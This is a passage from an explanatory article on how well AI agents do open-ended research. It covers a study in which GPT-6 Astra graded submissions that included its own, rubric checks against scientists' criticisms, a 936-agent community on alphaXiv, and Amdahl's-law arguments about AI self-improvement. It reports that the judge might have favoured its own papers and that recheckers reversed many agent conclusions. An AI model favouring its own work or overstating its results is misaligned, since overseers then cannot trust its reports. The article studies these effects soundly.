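GPT-6 Astra graded every submission, including its own, and came first on both rubrics. It judged each paper four times, and an item passed only if at least three of the four verdicts were favourable.

Astra failed four of its own papers on integrity and all 15 on sufficiency, so it did not simply pass its own work. It may still have graded its own papers slightly more leniently than its rivals'. Lee and colleagues checked the grading by asking the original scientists to read anonymous papers by Claude Opus 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but this check can't detect such a bias because it included none of Astra's papers.

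They also had Claude Opus 5.5 judge 52 of the submissions and compared the two judges' consistency. They chose Astra because it gave the same overall grade all four times for 86.5% of submissions, against 57.7% for Opus 5.5. To detect favouritism, it would be more useful to compare whether the two judges rank the agents in the same order.

The consistency figures show that the headline result depends on the judge. Opus 5.5's four verdicts on whether a submission met all three conditions were unanimous for 51 of the 52 submissions (98.1%), and at least one of its verdicts on the other submission must have been a pass. On integrity and completeness together, Opus 5.5 was split on 11 of the 52, while Astra passed none of them. So Astra seems to be the stricter judge, and a different judge might have found a few valid papers.

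Claude Opus 5 also had two roles. It turned each scientist's two- or three-sentence proposal into a full specification and rubrics, then competed as one of the agents. The scientists made 112 edits to its drafts, about seven per study. One edit replaced a vague requirement to improve on the "vast majority" of five test functions with a requirement for a substantial speed-up on at least four. If writing the drafts gave Opus 5 an advantage, it was small, because all but two of the other agents passed more integrity items.

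### Does a rubric fix the target again?

Shadow evaluations still have a largely fixed target. People choose the question, decide what stays constant and define success, and the agent knows all of this from the start. The task is more open than one in AIRS-Bench, because the agent designs the experiments and no single number determines the result. But an agent that discovered that the proposed direction was misguided, or found something more interesting, would still fail. Lee and colleagues count unauthorised changes of scope as a fault, though they accept that such changes can be reasonable in research.

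Their check with the scientists gives some idea of what the rubrics miss. They split the scientists' comments into separate criticisms, then counted how many the rubrics covered and how often the automated judge reached the same verdict:

| Subject of the criticism | Criticisms | Covered by the rubric | Covered, and the judge agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the paper met its goal | 41 | 41 | 41 |
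| Major weaknesses | 133 | 125 | 104 |
| Quality and impact | 73 | 55 | 35 |

The system therefore captured every criticism about whether a paper had met its goal, but just under half of those about whether it was good science. One scientist complained that the papers "do not take the reader's hand and walk them through the findings". Another objected that a paper summarised earlier work without explaining how that work had motivated the new method. The judge had given that paper high marks on both relevant items because it compared its method with many others.

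The comparison is based on criticisms, so a judge that failed every paper would do well on it. It is still unknown whether the actual judge would recognise an excellent paper. The same doubt applies to the AI reviewers in the shadow evaluations, since they saw only papers that deserved rejection.

Experts can also give credit for results they didn't ask for. The Personas agent found that training a model only on the style of misaligned answers did not make it misbehave more widely, whereas training on harmful answers can. Africa listed this side result among the paper's strengths. Under a rubric written beforehand, it would have earned credit only if someone had thought to include it.

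Expert reading is slow, though, which is why Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers. Grading the 135 submissions to Into the Unknown took 63 hours, or about 28 minutes each. The two methods would work well together if a rubric caught the papers that are incomplete or don't match their own data, and experts read the rest, which on current results would be very few.

### A community of 936 agents

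A larger experiment gave agents more freedom to choose their own questions. From August to November 2026, 35 laboratories ran 936 agents on alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers. People chose the broad themes, models and budgets, while the agents chose specific hypotheses, ran experiments, criticised each other's work and published 936 studies. The organisers released their report on 19 November.

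The study found that only 20% of the agents' papers introduced a genuinely new method, concept or problem setting, compared with 89% of human papers, according to Times Higher Education. Without human direction, the agents tended to study small open-weight models and minor variations on existing benchmarks.

According to a Russian news report, *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), two AI judges rated 202 of the agents' papers against similar human preprints, without knowing which were which. On a ten-point scale, the human papers averaged 7.45 for novelty and the agents' papers 7.05. The agents' papers scored much higher on experimental rigour, averaging 9.02 against 7.00.

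The scores and the yes-or-no question are both supposed to measure novelty, but the gap is 0.4 points on the first and 69 percentage points on the second. The judges gave most papers a score of around 7, which may have hidden differences that the yes-or-no question brings out. But the yes-or-no question favours human papers, because human authors like to present their work as a new method with a name and often leave failed experiments unpublished. The agents acknowledged negative findings as often as positive ones, and a paper reporting that a known method doesn't work may be useful without introducing any concept. The real gap in originality is therefore probably smaller than the figures of 20% and 89% suggest, but the agents' choice of topics is good evidence that a gap exists.

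The high marks for rigour are a reason to be cautious about all of these ratings. Báo Mới's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026), a Vietnamese report, says that important objections from reviewers led to 156 checks in which someone reran the code and examined the data, and that 77 of these checks reversed the main conclusion. These were disputed cases, so the error rate across all 936 papers is probably lower than half, but that many reversals are still hard to reconcile with an average of 9 out of 10 for rigour. The report also notes that nobody had fully verified the laboratories' own statements about how much people had intervened.

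People can judge novelty too. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, invited scientists who had written 121,640 recent preprints to rate AI-generated ideas based on their own papers. About one in 18 took part, or 6,749 scientists. The study found that models without step-by-step reasoning kept producing a narrow set of similar ideas. Rating ideas one at a time can miss this problem, because an idea may look original to the scientist who receives it even if the model gives everyone much the same one.

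However, a good idea may not produce a good result. Lee and colleagues cite earlier research in which the apparent novelty of AI-generated ideas largely disappeared once someone carried them out. Rating finished papers avoids that problem, but poor execution can then hide a good idea.

### How much AI progress needs open-ended research?

Even if agents can't yet do open-ended research, that may not slow AI development much. AI companies argue that their models already speed it up. R&D World reports that executives point to models writing production code and helping to post-train new models. Neither task requires an agent to choose a research question. METR's history of the NanoGPT speedrun gives this view some independent support, since most of the speed-up came from shallow and moderate changes. Kirgis and colleagues accept that the skills they tested may not be the ones that matter most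 for faster progress.

Their essay for AI as Normal Technology nevertheless takes the other side. It expects agents to bring rapid gains where success is easy to measure, as with the efficiency of AI systems, but doubts that this will lead to broad self-improvement. The argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about speeding up only part of a process. If agents make a share $p$ of the work $s$ times faster, then

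$$\text{overall speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose agents do 80% of the work 100 times faster and people do the rest at their usual pace. Research as a whole becomes only 4.8 times faster, and even infinitely fast agents couldn't raise that above 5. If agents do 95% of the work 100 times faster, research as a whole becomes about 17 times faster.

Both sides can accept the formula, but they disagree about the share that agents can't speed up and whether it will shrink. Running many experiments can replace some human judgement. A team that can test 20 ideas doesn't need to guess which one is best, and Anthropic's agents made a lot of progress on the weak-to-strong problem this way. But this works only if good ideas get better scores, and the methods that Anthropic's agents found by aiming at one prompt-injection benchmark did little or nothing to improve results on two others. Someone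 has to notice when a measure has stopped being useful, and neither the shadow evaluations nor Into the Unknown suggests that agents do this reliably.

People can also make those decisions themselves and leave the rest to agents, which is roughly how researchers at OpenAI describe their work. Human judgement then limits the pace of progress but doesn't stop it. An idea's value doesn't depend on how many hours it took, so a few good decisions could still produce large gains, as the choice to pursue Muon did.

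Neither side is impartial. The companies sell the agents, and several of the shadow evaluations' lead researchers were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. The researchers disclose this, and they recruited collaborators with different views. Some of those collaborators disagree with the diagnosis that the agents lacked creativity, and think the agents reasoned badly or stuck to an early conclusion.

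How long the bottleneck lasts will depend on its cause. Better scaffolds and more careful checking might stop an agent from giving up too early, but a lack of original ideas could be harder to fix. Into the Unknown gives some evidence of improvement, since Claude Opus 5.5 passed 80% of the direction items and Opus 4.8 passed only 60%. However, those items mostly reward carrying out someone else's idea well. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations with newer models and more papers, which should give better evidence of whether agents are also improving at knowing when to change course.
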